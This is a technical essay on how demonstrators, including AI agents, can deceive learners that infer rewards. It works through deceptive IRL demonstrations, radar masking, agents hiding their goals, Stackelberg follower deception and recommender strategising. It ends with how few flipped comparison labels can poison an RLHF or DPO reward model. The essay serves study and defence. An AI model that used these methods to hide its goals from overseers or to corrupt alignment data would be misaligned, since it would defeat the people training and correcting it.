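This method can also fail if an honest demonstrator turns deceptive. Suppose the first traveller starts splitting 50–50 to hide a fear of storms, and so loses 0.5 points per trip, while the builder still uses the bound of 0.27. The learner concludes that the penalty is at most 5.4, which excludes the true value of 10. A bound of 0.5 would have kept the true penalty in the set. Nothing signals the mistake, because a penalty of zero makes both routes equally good and so satisfies any bound. In general, a reward that is equal everywhere satisfies any bound, so even contradictory demonstrations never leave the set empty. To guard against deception, the builder would have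 to base each bound on how much reward the demonstrator might sacrifice to deceive, which the builder can't infer from past skill.

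## How can a demonstrator mislead the learner on purpose, and at what cost?

The traveller who splits trips evenly to hide a fear of storms gives up about 0.23 points of true reward per trip. How much a demonstrator has to give up depends on what they want the learner to believe. The military strategists Bell and Whaley distinguished "hiding the true" from "showing the false", and *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) applies the distinction to agents that pursue rewards. A demonstrator who hides the true reward accepts any learned reward that is far enough from it, while one who shows a false reward wants the learner to infer that particular reward.

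Both look for the behaviour that achieves this at the smallest loss of true reward, compared with their honest habits. Planting a false reward never costs less than hiding by the same distance, because someone who hides could always choose that false reward too. At the fork, where the true storm penalty is 10 and the learner assumes β = 1, the prices are:

| Penalty the learner infers | Valley trips | Change in true reward per trip |
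|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88% | +0.15 |
| 10 | 73% | 0 |
| 0 | 50% | −0.23 |
| −10 | 27% | −0.46 |

A traveller who only wants the learner to be wrong by 10 should therefore exaggerate. A traveller who pretends to dread storms twice as much takes the worse road less often and so scores higher. This is a real gain only if avoiding the worse road takes no extra effort, but either way, exaggerating the dread sacrifices much less than denying it.

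For one-off choices, the Boltzmann formula links the loss exactly to the KL divergence between the deceptive and the honest behaviour:

β × loss = KL divergence + entropy of the deceptive choices − entropy of the honest choices.

For the even split, that is 0.12 + 0.11 = 0.23. By Theorem 3 of Hong and colleagues, as repaired earlier, an error of size e requires a divergence of at least c × e² / 2. So if the deceptive choices are at least as random as the honest ones, the demonstrator loses at least c × e² / (2β) points per choice to cause that error. When the learner allows penalties from 0 to 10, the minimum loss for an error of 10 is about 0.1 points per trip, a little under half of the even split's actual loss.

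### Cheap lies and expensive ones

Suppose that storms still cost 10 but no longer end the trip, and that discounting doesn't matter. The traveller repeatedly chooses between two roads that differ only in the risk of a storm, and wants the learner to believe in a penalty of −10, meaning that the traveller enjoys storms. To plant this reward, the traveller has to swap the frequencies of the two roads:

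| Extra storm risk | Gap in value | Safer road, honest | Safer road, deceptive | True reward lost per trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | 52.5% | 47.5% | 0.005 |
| 10% | 1 | 73% | 27% | 0.46 |
| 50% | 5 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 4.9 |

When the gap is small, the loss grows with its square, because a larger gap increases both the number of wrong choices required and the loss from each one. Demonstrators therefore lose very little by falsifying choices between options they value almost equally, but these false choices can do serious harm if the learner extrapolates from them. A machine that had seen only the 1% roads would later send the traveller down a road with a 50% risk, losing 5 points per trip.

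A learner is much harder to mislead if its data also include high-stakes choices. Suppose the data contain equal numbers of all three kinds of choice, and the learner fits a single penalty to them. If the traveller lies only on the 1% roads, the estimate falls from 10 to about 9.9. If they lie on the 10% roads as well, it falls to about 4.9, which still implies that they dislike storms. In that case no single penalty fits all three frequencies, so checking the fit could also reveal a problem.

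Choices between almost equally good options are weak evidence, so the deceiver has to falsify many of them. Suppose the learner starts with even odds between penalties of 10 and −10, and the traveller wants to push the odds to 1,000 to 1 in favour of the false one. With β = 1, each point of reward that the traveller gives up by swapping frequencies adds, on average, one unit to the natural logarithm of the odds. The traveller therefore gives up about 6.9 points in total at any of the three stakes, which is less than the 10 points earned by reaching the town once. The deception takes about 1,400 trips on the 1% roads, 15 on the 10% roads, and one or two on the 50% roads.

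### Masking a utility function

The learners in this example assume a particular formula for how people choose. Revealed preference, a method from economics, assumes only that a person maximises some utility function (the economists' term for a reward function) within a budget. *Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry, 2022) studies how to mislead an observer who uses this method. The problem is called inverse-inverse reinforcement learning because the agent designs its behaviour to frustrate inverse reinforcement learning.

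Suppose a shopper faces a list of prices α_t in round t, buys a basket β_t, and always spends exactly 1. Afriat's theorem states that some increasing utility function explains all the purchases if and only if there are numbers u_t and positive numbers λ_t such that, for every pair of rounds s and t,

u_s ≤ u_t + λ_t × α_t·(β_s − β_t).

Here u_t is the utility of basket t, and λ_t is the utility gained per unit of extra budget. The term α_t·(β_s − β_t) is how much more basket s would have cost at round t's prices. If basket s was cheaper and the shopper still bought basket t, basket s must be worth less to them.

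A finite record of a demonstrator's choices is usually consistent with many utility functions. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, explains that an observer who needs a single answer can choose one near the centre of this set. A utility function that fits the choices by a wide margin lies closer to the centre, so it is at greater risk of exposure than one near the edge.

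The application is a cognitive radar, which adapts its signal to what it is tracking to maximise a utility function. A hostile target can manoeuvre, watch how the radar responds, and try to infer that function to jam the radar more effectively. The target's manoeuvres correspond to prices, and the precision with which the radar measures each component of the target's motion corresponds to the basket.

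The feasibility margin measures how easily the true utility function satisfies Afriat's inequalities. The radar chooses a masking coefficient η between 0 and 1, where 0 leaves the margin unchanged and 1 removes it. It then looks for the responses that lose the least total utility while keeping each response within the budget and the new margin at or below (1 − η) times the old one. Krishnamurthy notes that the margin condition is not convex, so a solver can at best find a local solution. Other responses that meet both conditions may therefore lose less utility than the ones the solver finds.

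A two-round example shows why masking can be cheap. The prices are (1, 2) and then (2, 1), and the utility of a response is the sum of the square roots of its two parts. An honest radar responds with (0.67, 0.17) and then (0.17, 0.67). If the slopes of the true utility function take the place of λ_t × α_t, both inequalities hold with 0.31 to spare. A radar that keeps its two responses mirror images of each other can reduce that margin as follows:

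| Masking coefficient η | First response | Utility lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.67, 0.17) | 0 |
| 0.5 | (0.57, 0.21) | 0.5% |
| 0.9 | (0.44, 0.28) | 2.6% |
| 1 | (0.33, 0.33) | 5.7% |

Halving the margin lowers utility by only half a percent because utility is nearly flat around its maximum, while the margin starts to fall as soon as the radar departs from that maximum. At η = 1 the radar gives the same response to both manoeuvres. A radar whose utility depended only on its less precise measurement would do the same, so complete masking here also misleads the learner towards a specific false utility function.

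The published definitions of the margin differ when there are more than two rounds. As printed, Krishnamurthy's formula takes the largest amount by which any inequality holds. *Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* takes the smallest amount for its version of the test, which better fits the description of the margin as a distance from the edge of the set. The choice affects how much the radar must give up to mislead the learner, because it can reduce the smallest amount by changing its responses in only two rounds.

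### The radar simulations

Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry first tested the idea in *How can a Cognitive Radar Mask its Cognition?* (2021), on 50 simulated rounds with two components. In *How can a Radar Mask its Cognition?* (2022), they extended it to four components, with one task in which the radar adapts its waveform and another in which it divides its beam among targets. The radar lost more utility as η increased in both tasks, and they conclude that small sacrifices of utility were enough to confuse the observer considerably.

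They also report that, for the same η, a radar with a quadratic utility needed about a tenth as much perturbation as one with a square-root utility. This comparison is hard to interpret because their algorithm assumes that utility is concave, so that each extra unit adds no more than the last, and the quadratic utility isn't. A radar that maximises a quadratic utility without any perturbation can already violate the inequalities when the observer fills in the true utilities and slopes.

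If the target's measurements are noisy, the target has to replace Afriat's exact test with a statistical one. The radar then chooses responses that make the target more likely to conclude, wrongly, that the radar isn't maximising anything. As the radar puts more weight on causing this error, its response approaches a constant, as in the last row of the table.

*Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* considers a target that knows a radar's utility function, the ratio of signal to interference and noise, and wants to learn its resource limits, rather than the reverse. The radar responds as if its limits were different, choosing the smallest total squared change in them that achieves the desired masking. In a simulation with 100 rounds and six components, the required violation of the limits rose as η increased from 0.05 to 0.95.

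The paper also asks how often the method fails when the radar has only a noisy estimate of the utility function that the target's probes create. For K rounds, its sample-complexity theorem bounds the probability of failure by

Φ(2LΔκ / √tr(Σ))^K,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, L limits how steep the utility function is, Δ limits the spread of the amounts by which the inequalities hold, κ limits a ratio of slopes, and tr(Σ) is the total variance of the noise. If the expression in brackets is 1, then Φ is 0.84, and after 100 rounds the bound is about 3 in 100 million.

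Oddly, because the noise is in the theorem's denominator, a noisier estimate gives a stronger guarantee when the other constants are fixed, and a nearly perfect estimate gives almost none. The proof also treats the noise as independent of the responses that the radar calculated from it. This is harmless at one step if the budget has a constant slope, as in the simulation, but it is doubtful in general.

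A more basic limitation is that the simulations measure the margin by which the true utility function passes the test, but not how far the observer's final choice is from the true function or how badly that choice would predict the radar's next response. Even when the margin is small, the observer might still choose a utility function close to the true one.

### Hiding a destination

Liu and colleagues measure more directly what an observer comes to believe. Their observer starts with a short list of possible rewards and watches a single journey. In their example, a driver in Paris has three possible destinations and takes a route that makes some progress towards all three.

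For each destination, the simulated observer adds up how much value the driver would have wasted so far if that were the goal, then uses the Boltzmann formula to convert the totals into probabilities. If the driver would have wasted 2 points in heading for either of two destinations and 6 in heading for a third, the observer assigns them probabilities of 49.5%, 49.5% and 0.9%.

The first deceptive policy uses ambiguity. Among the moves that still make progress towards the real goal, it picks the one that leaves the observer's probabilities most evenly spread across the possible destinations. It ignores a false destination once heading that way would no longer make sense, which stops the agent from zigzagging. The second policy uses irrationality. It gives weight 1 − α to a move's value for the real goal and weight α to how irrational the journey looks for every possible destination.

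The researchers tested the policies in two settings, a path-planning simulator and the game Pacman. At each point along a path, they took the probability that the observer gave to the likeliest false goal and subtracted the probability it gave to the true one. The averages were:

| Policy | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Honest | −0.24 |
| Ambiguity | −0.16 |
| Irrationality, α = 0.3 | −0.13 |
| Irrationality, α = 0.5 | −0.009 |

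The paper gives the last value of α as 0.5 in its design and 0.6 in its results. All three deceptive policies differed significantly from the honest one, although the evidence for ambiguity was fairly weak (p = 0.04). None of the averages is positive, so the observer still slightly favoured the true goal over a whole journey. The policies mainly delayed recognition, which is all they could do in path planning because the agent eventually reaches its goal.

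The ambiguous agent took shorter paths than either irrational agent, and with α = 0.5 some paths were more than four times as long as the honest route. Liu and colleagues conclude that an honest agent may be preferable when privacy matters only a little.

They also showed parts of the path-planning journeys to 69 people, after warning them that the agent might be hiding its destination. After a quarter of the journey, the participants' guesses were close to random even for honest agents. The deceptive policies worked better with five possible destinations than with three. With three, participants who had seen three quarters of the journey identified the ambiguous agent's destination more often than the honest agent's. The difference was less than 3%, and the researchers attribute it to noise.

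### When a lie pays

Deceiving the learner can lower the demonstrator's reward, but it can also raise it if the learner acts on what it has learned. Game theorists study this in Stackelberg games, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower then responds. A leader who doesn't know the follower's payoffs can try to learn them from the follower's responses, and the follower can mislead the leader by responding as if those payoffs were different.

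*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a security agency that can patrol one of two conservation areas while a poacher attacks one of them. Either type of poacher loses 1 if caught. A successful attack is worth 1 in either area to a type B poacher, but 3 in area 1 and 1/3 in area 2 to a type A poacher. The agency gains about 1 if it catches the poacher and loses 1 if it doesn't.

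Against type A, the agency's best strategy is to patrol area 1 three quarters of the time, which gives the poacher an expected payoff of 0 and the agency 0.5. Against type B, it should patrol each area half the time. If a type A poacher always responds as type B would, the agency splits its patrols evenly, and the poacher attacks area 1 for an expected payoff of 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1. The agency's payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.

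In this model the follower can only imitate a type on a known list. Birmpas, Gan and colleagues remove that restriction in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (2020). They prove that if the leader learns only from the follower's responses, the follower can sustain an outcome if and only if that outcome gives the leader at least her maximin utility, the most she can guarantee herself whatever the follower does.

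The follower sustains such an outcome by giving the desired response to the desired commitment and threatening to answer every other commitment in the way that is worst for the leader. The threat fails if the outcome gives the leader less than her maximin utility, because her maximin strategy guarantees her more.

Threats like these could look suspicious. A follower with real payoffs divides the leader's possible strategies into convex regions, with one best response in each, and arbitrary threats need not fit that pattern. Birmpas and colleagues show that the follower can achieve just as much with false responses that do fit it. They also show that he can always compute, in polynomial time, a complete table of false payoffs that leads to the best outcome he can induce. If the table would give the leader several equally good commitments, the follower can adjust it so that only the one he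 wants is optimal, at an arbitrarily small loss.

The theorem shows that the list of types matters little in the poacher example. The agency can guarantee itself about −0.0025 by patrolling almost evenly. A type A poacher who could fake any responses would therefore earn at most about 1.005, compared with 1 from imitating type B. In other games the gain can be much larger. Birmpas and colleagues give an example in which deception raises the follower's payoff from α to 1, where α can be arbitrarily close to zero.

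Both papers count only the final outcome and leave out any reward the follower gives up while the leader is still learning. The road example suggests how to include it. If teaching the learner the false penalty loses the deceiver 6.9 points, the deceiver has a net gain once the learner has made seven later decisions that are each one point better for the deceiver than they would have been without the deception. Whether deception is worthwhile depends heavily on how long the learner will keep using what it learned.

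### A learner that expects deception

The agency can stop a type A poacher from imitating type B by patrolling area 1 very slightly more than half the time against anyone who behaves like type B. A real type B poacher then attacks area 2, so a type A poacher who keeps up the imitation must attack area 2 as well. The imitator's expected payoff is about −0.33 (the paper gives −1), which is worse than the 0 from being honest. If the two types are equally likely, the agency's average payoff is 0.2475, compared with 0.25 if poachers never lied and 0 if the agency ignored the possibility of lying.

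A target that suspects a radar of masking could also choose more extreme manoeuvres, so that masking reduces the radar's utility further. In the two-round example, giving the same response to both manoeuvres reduced the radar's utility by 5.7%. With prices of (1, 10) and (10, 1), it would reduce it by more than 42%. This is the same defence as watching the traveller choose on the 50% roads, and it is available only to a learner that can influence which choices the demonstrator faces.

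Gan and colleagues prove that such countermeasures are hard to compute in general. If the leader fixes one strategy for each type the follower might claim to be, no efficient algorithm can even approximate the best plan within any meaningful ratio, unless P = NP. The problem becomes tractable if the leader may choose at random among several strategies for each type and requires that no follower gain by lying, a condition related to strategyproofness.

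A leader who ignores the possibility of deception can do far worse than one who allows for it. In another of the paper's games, the first receives an arbitrarily small payoff, while the second receives 0.5. But deception sometimes helps both sides. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma where the leader moves first, an honest follower would always defect, so both players receive −2. A follower who pretends to value mutual cooperation persuades the leader to cooperate, and both receive −1.

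The radar papers assume that the target doesn't know about the masking. Pattanayak and colleagues leave the case of an informed target open, because the game may not have a unique equilibrium in which neither side randomizes. Their method also requires the radar to know which inference algorithm the target uses, so the target could weaken the disguise by switching algorithms.

Suspicion can also lead observers to misread honest demonstrators. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the 69 forewarned participants on average rated some false destination as more likely than the true one early in the journeys, even when the agent was honest. The simulated observer never did this. The researchers suggest that people mistook an honest agent's direct route for a trick.

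## Do people change their behaviour because a machine is learning from it?

The radars, the poachers and the agents that hid their destinations were all simulated or hypothetical. Real people also change their behaviour when someone is learning from it, sometimes to help the learner. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) compared people doing a task with people teaching it by demonstration.

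Their model of a teacher has three layers:

1. A person who is only doing the task follows the Boltzmann-rational model.
2. An observer who assumes this sees a path j and uses Bayes' rule to calculate P(R | j), the probability of each candidate reward R.
3. A teacher who knows the true reward R chooses each path with probability proportional to P(R | j)^α. At α = 0 the teacher picks paths at random, and at a very large α the teacher always picks the most informative one.

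In a small example adapted from the paper's appendix, a walker starts in the middle of the bottom row of a grid three squares wide and two high. The goal is in one of the top corners, and the observer doesn't know which. To reach the left corner, the walker can go left and then up, or up and then left. Someone who is only doing the task has no reason to prefer either route, but going left first tells the observer more, because a walker heading for the right corner might also start by going up. If each move has a 10% chance of being wrong, the observer is 90% sure of the left corner after seeing up-then-left and 98% sure after seeing left-then-up. A teacher with α = 10 therefore chooses left-then-up 69% of the time.

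The first experiment had 59 participants and used a grid with three possible goals. The researchers paid one group for reaching the goal and the other group, the teachers, according to how well a partner did after seeing their moves. For the two goals where the model predicted a difference, the teachers took the more informative route an average of 1.82 times out of 3, compared with 1.05 for the other group. The teachers also swerved more often on their way to the third goal, although the model didn't predict that they would.

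In the second experiment, 58 people crossed a grid with tiles of three colours, each either safe or carrying a 2-point penalty. Teachers went back and forth over safe tiles to show that they were safe. They revisited squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for the others. The two groups still won about the same number of points.

Ho and colleagues then gave both groups' paths to a standard maximum-likelihood learner, which assumes that everyone is only doing the task. It learned the rewards more accurately from the teachers' paths, although these violated that assumption.

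Teaching can help or mislead such a learner, depending on how much data it has and which rewards it considers. Suppose a teacher at the fork has an α of 2 and thinks the learner is deciding between storm penalties of 10 and −10. The teacher then takes the valley 88% of the time instead of 73%. If the learner really is deciding between those two penalties and sees only one trip, its chance of being right rises from 73% to 88%. But a learner that considers every possible penalty and sees thousands of trips infers a penalty of 20 instead of 10.

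### Mistaking doing for teaching

A learner can draw stronger conclusions from a demonstration if it correctly assumes that the person is teaching. Ho, Cushman and colleagues explain that teaching demonstrations rely on a shared understanding that the actor means to convey something, which makes each pause, repetition and exaggeration meaningful. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask what happens when the learner is wrong about whether the person is teaching. They call people who are only doing the task literal and people who are teaching it pedagogic, and they use the same names for learners, depending on which kind of person the learner assumes.

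In their example, walking on the pavement is known to be allowed, and a robot has to learn whether walking on the grass is allowed too. If grass is allowed, a literal person uses either surface equally often, while a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. If grass is forbidden, both keep to the pavement. After seeing someone on the pavement, a literal robot that started with even odds puts the chance that grass is allowed at one in three, while a pedagogic robot puts it at zero.

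To see the cost of each mistake, suppose that crossing the grass gains the robot 3 points if it is allowed and loses 1 if it isn't. Staying on the pavement earns nothing. The literal robot always crosses, because even a one-in-three chance makes that worthwhile. The pedagogic robot crosses only if it saw the person do so. Their average scores are:

| | Literal person | Pedagogic person |
|---|---|---|
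| Literal robot | 1 | 1 |
| Pedagogic robot | 0.75 | 1.5 |

Milli and Dragan prove that a pedagogic robot with a literal person never does better than a literal robot with a pedagogic person, in any game where the two share a payoff. The proof has three steps:

1. The literal robot is the best possible partner for a literal person, so replacing it with a pedagogic robot cannot raise the score.
2. A pedagogic person does at least as well with the literal robot as a literal person does.
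3. So the literal robot with a pedagogic person scores at least as much as the literal robot with a literal person, which in turn scores at least as much as the pedagogic robot with a literal person.

Step 2 assumes that teaching doesn't make the literal learner worse. The teacher at the fork violates this assumption when the learner sees thousands of trips and the payoff is the accuracy of the learner's estimate.

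The theorem compares two mistakes involving different people, so it doesn't determine which robot to build. In the grass example, the pedagogic robot scores higher on average if more than a third of people are pedagogic. The literal robot is the safer choice for a builder who has no idea how common teaching is, because its worst score is never lower than the pedagogic robot's.

Milli and Dragan also tested both kinds of learner on the coloured-tile data from Ho and colleagues. As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic learner did significantly worse with literal people than the literal learner did with pedagogic people. The literal learner was also slightly, but not significantly, more accurate than the pedagogic learner even when people were trying to teach.

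One reason is that people who were asked to teach didn't all do so in the way the model assumes. The pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70% of them, while the literal model was the better fit for 90% of the people who were only doing the task. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which 70% followed the pedagogic model and the rest followed the literal model, the pedagogic learner's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal learner's barely changed. But the pedagogic learner still did better than the literal one, so the real teachers must have differed from the model in other ways too.

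A mixture of the two models predicted the teachers' behaviour much better, but using it didn't make the learner more accurate. Milli and Dragan prove that a better predictor of behaviour can be worse for inferring rewards. Their example has nine observations of people who each have one of two rewards. The better predictor matches the observed frequencies exactly. It leads to worse inferences only because the learner assumes that both rewards are equally common, when six of the nine observations come from people with the second reward. The worse predictor's errors happen to compensate for this assumption. The proof therefore shows that two mistakes can cancel, but it doesn't explain why the mixture failed to help on the real data.

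### Likes and skips

People may also change their behaviour to get something from the learner. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) predicted that users of recommendation systems would rarely do this, and that when they did, they would often be trying to promote their favourite creators. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) used a music player they had built to test whether people do this. They recruited 750 people and analysed the behaviour of 657.

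Each person listened to songs for two five-minute sessions. The researchers told half of them that they would receive personal recommendations at the end, and told the rest that the study was about the general population's tastes. Before the second session, they told one group that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, another that it would give more weight to listening time, and a third nothing about the weighting. The player chose songs at random throughout, so any difference between the groups came from what people believed.

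| What people believed | Compared with | Change in likes and dislikes per session |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm focuses on likes and dislikes | No information | +2.9 |
| The algorithm focuses on listening time | No information | −3.0 |
| They will get personal recommendations | The study is about general tastes | +3.6 |

People who thought the algorithm focused on likes and dislikes rated 11.7 songs on average, and those who thought it focused on listening time rated 6.4. The promise of recommendations also led people to skip three more songs within the first five seconds. Cen and colleagues suggest that these people sampled songs quickly to give the algorithm more feedback, even though this meant enjoying the music less.

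Participants sometimes do what they think an experimenter wants, which could explain why people pressed "like" more often after hearing that likes mattered. This explains the drop in the listening-time group less convincingly, because that group's instructions never mentioned likes.

People who expected recommendations didn't respond more strongly to information about the algorithm than people who had nothing to gain, which is hard to explain if self-interest was the only motive. Cen and colleagues call this surprising and suggest that people already believed that likes were the most effective signal. Some participants may also have wanted to give the researchers useful data.

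In a survey afterwards, about 47% of participants described behaving strategically on the platforms they normally use. That figure is rough, because the researchers had ChatGPT classify the written answers in ten separate sessions, and the estimate has a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. One participant gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated because they wanted to hear more punk. Another clicked "like" on videos they disliked and "dislike" on videos they enjoyed, to stop YouTube from learning their tastes.

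The experiment measured feedback but didn't fit a model of anyone's preferences, so it can't show how much the inferred preferences would have changed. That depends on how the learner interprets a like. The thumbs-up for the Blink-182 song would mislead a learner about that song but give it accurate information about the genre.

### What a platform would infer

In *Recommending to Strategic Users*, Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023) use a mathematical model to work out how users' attempts to influence their recommendations would change a platform's conclusions. They based the model partly on a survey of 100 TikTok users in the United States, about 60% of whom said they took steps to influence their feed. About 21% said they made sure to watch the kinds of video they wanted more of, and 17% said they used explicit signals such as likes and follows. Around 30% said they would watch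 a wider range of videos in a private mode that didn't record what they watched.

In the model, a platform first commits to a rule for turning a new user's viewing into a recommendation, then observes what the user watches and recommends one type of content. In one example, a majority and a minority both enjoy mainstream videos, but each also has its own favourite type. The platform assumes that users' viewing reflects what they like. Minority users worry that it will mistake them for majority users, so they avoid mainstream videos they would enjoy and watch everything of their own type, including videos they don't like. The platform concludes that the minority has no interest in mainstream videos and likes every video of its own type. Majority users have no reason to change what they watch.

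Each minority user benefits from exaggerating, given how the others behave, but the exaggeration makes the platform's picture of the group less accurate. Haupt and colleagues prove that when there are only two types of user, a member of a group that exaggerates would do at least as well if the whole group watched honestly. They propose, among other remedies, that the platform promise not to use mainstream viewing in its recommendations, so that minority users would have no reason to avoid mainstream content.

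These conclusions assume that users know the platform's policy exactly, but survey respondents relied on informal theories of how TikTok works. Their answers were also self-reported, and Haupt and colleagues didn't check them against what respondents actually watched.

Strategic behaviour can also improve a platform's recommendations. In an example from *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (2023), a user enjoys a few comedy videos unlike the rest of what they watch. If the user clicked on them, the platform would misjudge what else to recommend, so the user ignores them. Both the user and the platform end up better off than if the user had clicked on everything they liked, because ignoring the videos compensates for an existing error in the platform's model of users.

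### Teaching a machine to be fair

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, studied people who changed their behaviour to give an AI better habits. In five experiments, participants played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and neither gets anything if the other rejects the proposal. According to WashU, the researchers' university, each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, and the payouts were between $1 and $6.

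People who thought they were training an AI were consistently more likely to hold out for a fair share, even when this lost them money. The change persisted after the researchers told them their decisions would no longer train the AI.

A learner would probably infer from this that people care more about fairness than they otherwise appear to. Suppose a Boltzmann learner with β = 1 assigns a value of 2 minus a fairness penalty to accepting an unfair offer of $2, and a value of zero to rejecting it. If someone usually accepts 73% of such offers, the learner infers a penalty of 1. If the same person accepts only half of them while training an AI, the learner infers a penalty of 2.

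It isn't obvious which estimate is wrong. The lower figure describes how the person plays for themselves, and the higher one may better describe how they want a machine to play. A builder who wants the lower figure may not get it by observing the person after training ends, because the new habit may remain.

### How close do people come to the worst case?

No participant in these experiments was asked to mislead the learner as much as possible. Ho and colleagues paid teachers for their partners' success, music-player users stood to gain from accurate recommendations, and the ultimatum-game players were trying to pass on a habit they approved of. The experiments show that people deviate on purpose, but not that they can find the most damaging deviation of a given size.

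In a very simple problem, people might find the most damaging deviation by accident. The teacher who takes the valley 88% of the time deviates from the learner's model by about 0.067 nats, and no other deviation that small would cause a larger error in the learner's estimate of the storm penalty. This is only because a traveller with two routes can deviate in two directions. The spike on the lever was far too narrow for anyone to hit by chance, or reliably on purpose.

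People would also need to know much more about the learner than these participants did. The music listeners knew only that the algorithm gave more weight to likes or to listening time, but finding the worst case requires the learner's whole formula. An experiment could give people that formula, pay them to mislead the learner, and compare the errors they cause with the largest error possible for deviations of the same size.

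## How many altered comparisons does it take to mislead a preference-trained reward model?

Someone who can edit a learner's data doesn't have to influence anyone's behaviour. This matters particularly for language models because developers train them partly on people's comparisons between responses, which often come from public datasets or outside annotators. Fu, Sharma and colleagues note in *PoisonBench* (2024) that the developer usually doesn't know the full history of the data.

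### From comparisons to a language model

The Bradley-Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952, gives the probability that a person prefers response A to response B as

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

This is the Boltzmann-rational model with β = 1 and two options. The traveller went through the valley 73% of the time when the value gap was 1, and 73% of labels likewise favour the better response when the reward gap is 1.

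A reward model, usually a neural network, gives each response a score. Developers train it by maximum likelihood, minimising the sum of −log σ(preferred score − rejected score) over the comparisons.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer trains a reward model on the comparisons, then trains the language model to produce responses that score highly. A penalty with weight τ limits the language model's KL divergence from a reference model, usually the language model as it was before the second stage. The best policy gives each response a probability proportional to its probability under the reference model times exp(r/τ), where r is the response's score.

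Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not train a separate reward model. By the same formula, the reward gap between A and B equals τ times the amount by which training has changed the log-odds of A against B. DPO substitutes that quantity for the reward gap in the Bradley-Terry loss and trains the language model directly. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) note in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* that the two methods have the same optimal policy.

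### Six labels out of a hundred

Suppose 100 people compare A with B, and 55 prefer A. The inferred reward gap is ln(55/45), or 0.20. If the reference model produces the two responses equally often and τ is 0.1, the trained language model's log-odds of producing A rather than B are 0.20/0.1 = 2, so it produces A 88% of the time.

If someone reverses six of the labels that favour A, the count becomes 49 to 51 and the gap falls to −0.04. The language model then produces A 40% of the time. A shift of six percentage points in the labels changes its behaviour by 48 points because dividing by τ makes the gap ten times as large.

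Reversing labels is the most efficient way to change this ranking, since each flip takes a vote from A and gives one to B:

| Alteration | Number needed | Resulting count |
|---|---|---|
| Flip labels that favour A | 6 | 49 to 51 |
| Add labels that favour B | 11 | 55 to 56 |
| Delete labels that favour A | 11 | 44 to 45 |

Random errors do much less harm. If someone flips ten labels at random, on average 5.5 of them favoured A and 4.5 favoured B, so A loses a net total of only one vote. A clear preference is also harder to reverse. If 90 people had preferred A, it would take 41 flips to give B the majority.

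The same arithmetic applies to public leaderboards that rank language models by users' votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) examines whether deleting a small fraction of the votes, such as 1%, changes the order of the fitted Bradley-Terry scores.

### The effect of one flip

Most datasets contain many pairs of responses, so counting votes for each pair isn't enough. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) simplifies the problem by working with gradients. The gradient measures how much the loss changes when each parameter changes slightly, and training converges where the total gradient over all the data is zero.

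They assume a log-linear policy, in which the log-odds between two responses equal θ·v. Here θ is the list of parameters, and v is the features of the preferred response minus those of the rejected one. The loss for one comparison is −log σ(z), where z = τ(θ·v − b) and b is a constant that depends on the reference model. The gradients before and after a flip are:

- Original label: the loss is −log σ(z), and its gradient is −τ(1 − σ(z))v.
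- Flipped label: the loss is −log σ(−z), and its gradient is τσ(z)v.

Subtracting the first gradient from the second gives τv. The parameters θ affect the two gradients only through z, which cancels, so flipping a comparison shifts the gradient by the same amount at every value of θ.

A reward model with linear features has the same property, so the effect of flipping some of the 100 labels is easy to calculate. When A's reward exceeds B's by d, the total gradient is 100σ(d) − 55, and each label flipped from A to B adds 1. At d = 0 the gradient is −5, so five flips produce a tie and a sixth gives B the higher reward. Making the model predict that 90% of people prefer B requires cancelling a gradient of 100 × 0.1 − 55 = −45, which takes 45 flips.

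To move the learner to a target θ†, an attacker needs a set of flips whose shifts add up to −g†, where g† is the gradient of the unaltered loss at θ†. If every feature vector has length at most 1, each shift has length at most 2τ, so the attacker needs at least ‖g†‖ / (2τ) flips. Such a set may not exist, and deciding whether it does is NP-hard in general.

In the 100-label example, five flips produce a tie whatever the value of τ, because DPO multiplies both the gradient at a tie and the shift from each flip by τ. Yang and colleagues point out that a smaller τ weakens each flip, so cancelling a fixed g† may take more flips, but g† also changes with τ. A smaller τ does increase the number of flips needed if the loss includes a separate penalty for moving the parameters away from the reference model, because that penalty doesn't shrink with τ.

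### When no small attack exists

Since the shifts are fixed, Yang and colleagues can also prove that some attacks are impossible. Let B be the length of the largest shift that any single flip causes. Let μ measure the greatest overlap between two shifts, from 0 if they are all at right angles to 1 if two of them lie along the same line. No K flips can make the target exactly optimal if

‖g†‖² > B² × (K + μK(K − 1)).

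Shifts in the same direction add up quickly, while shifts at right angles add up slowly. If ‖g†‖ is ten times B, this test rules out the following attacks:

| Overlap μ | Impossible with fewer than |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 flips |
| 0.1 | 28 flips |
| 0 | 100 flips |

For the 100 identical comparisons of A and B, where μ is 1, the test correctly shows that fewer than five flips cannot produce a tie. A second test in the paper limits the total shift by √K times the spectral norm of the matrix of shifts. The spectral norm is the most the matrix can stretch a vector of length 1, and in this example it is 10, so the second test rules out nothing.

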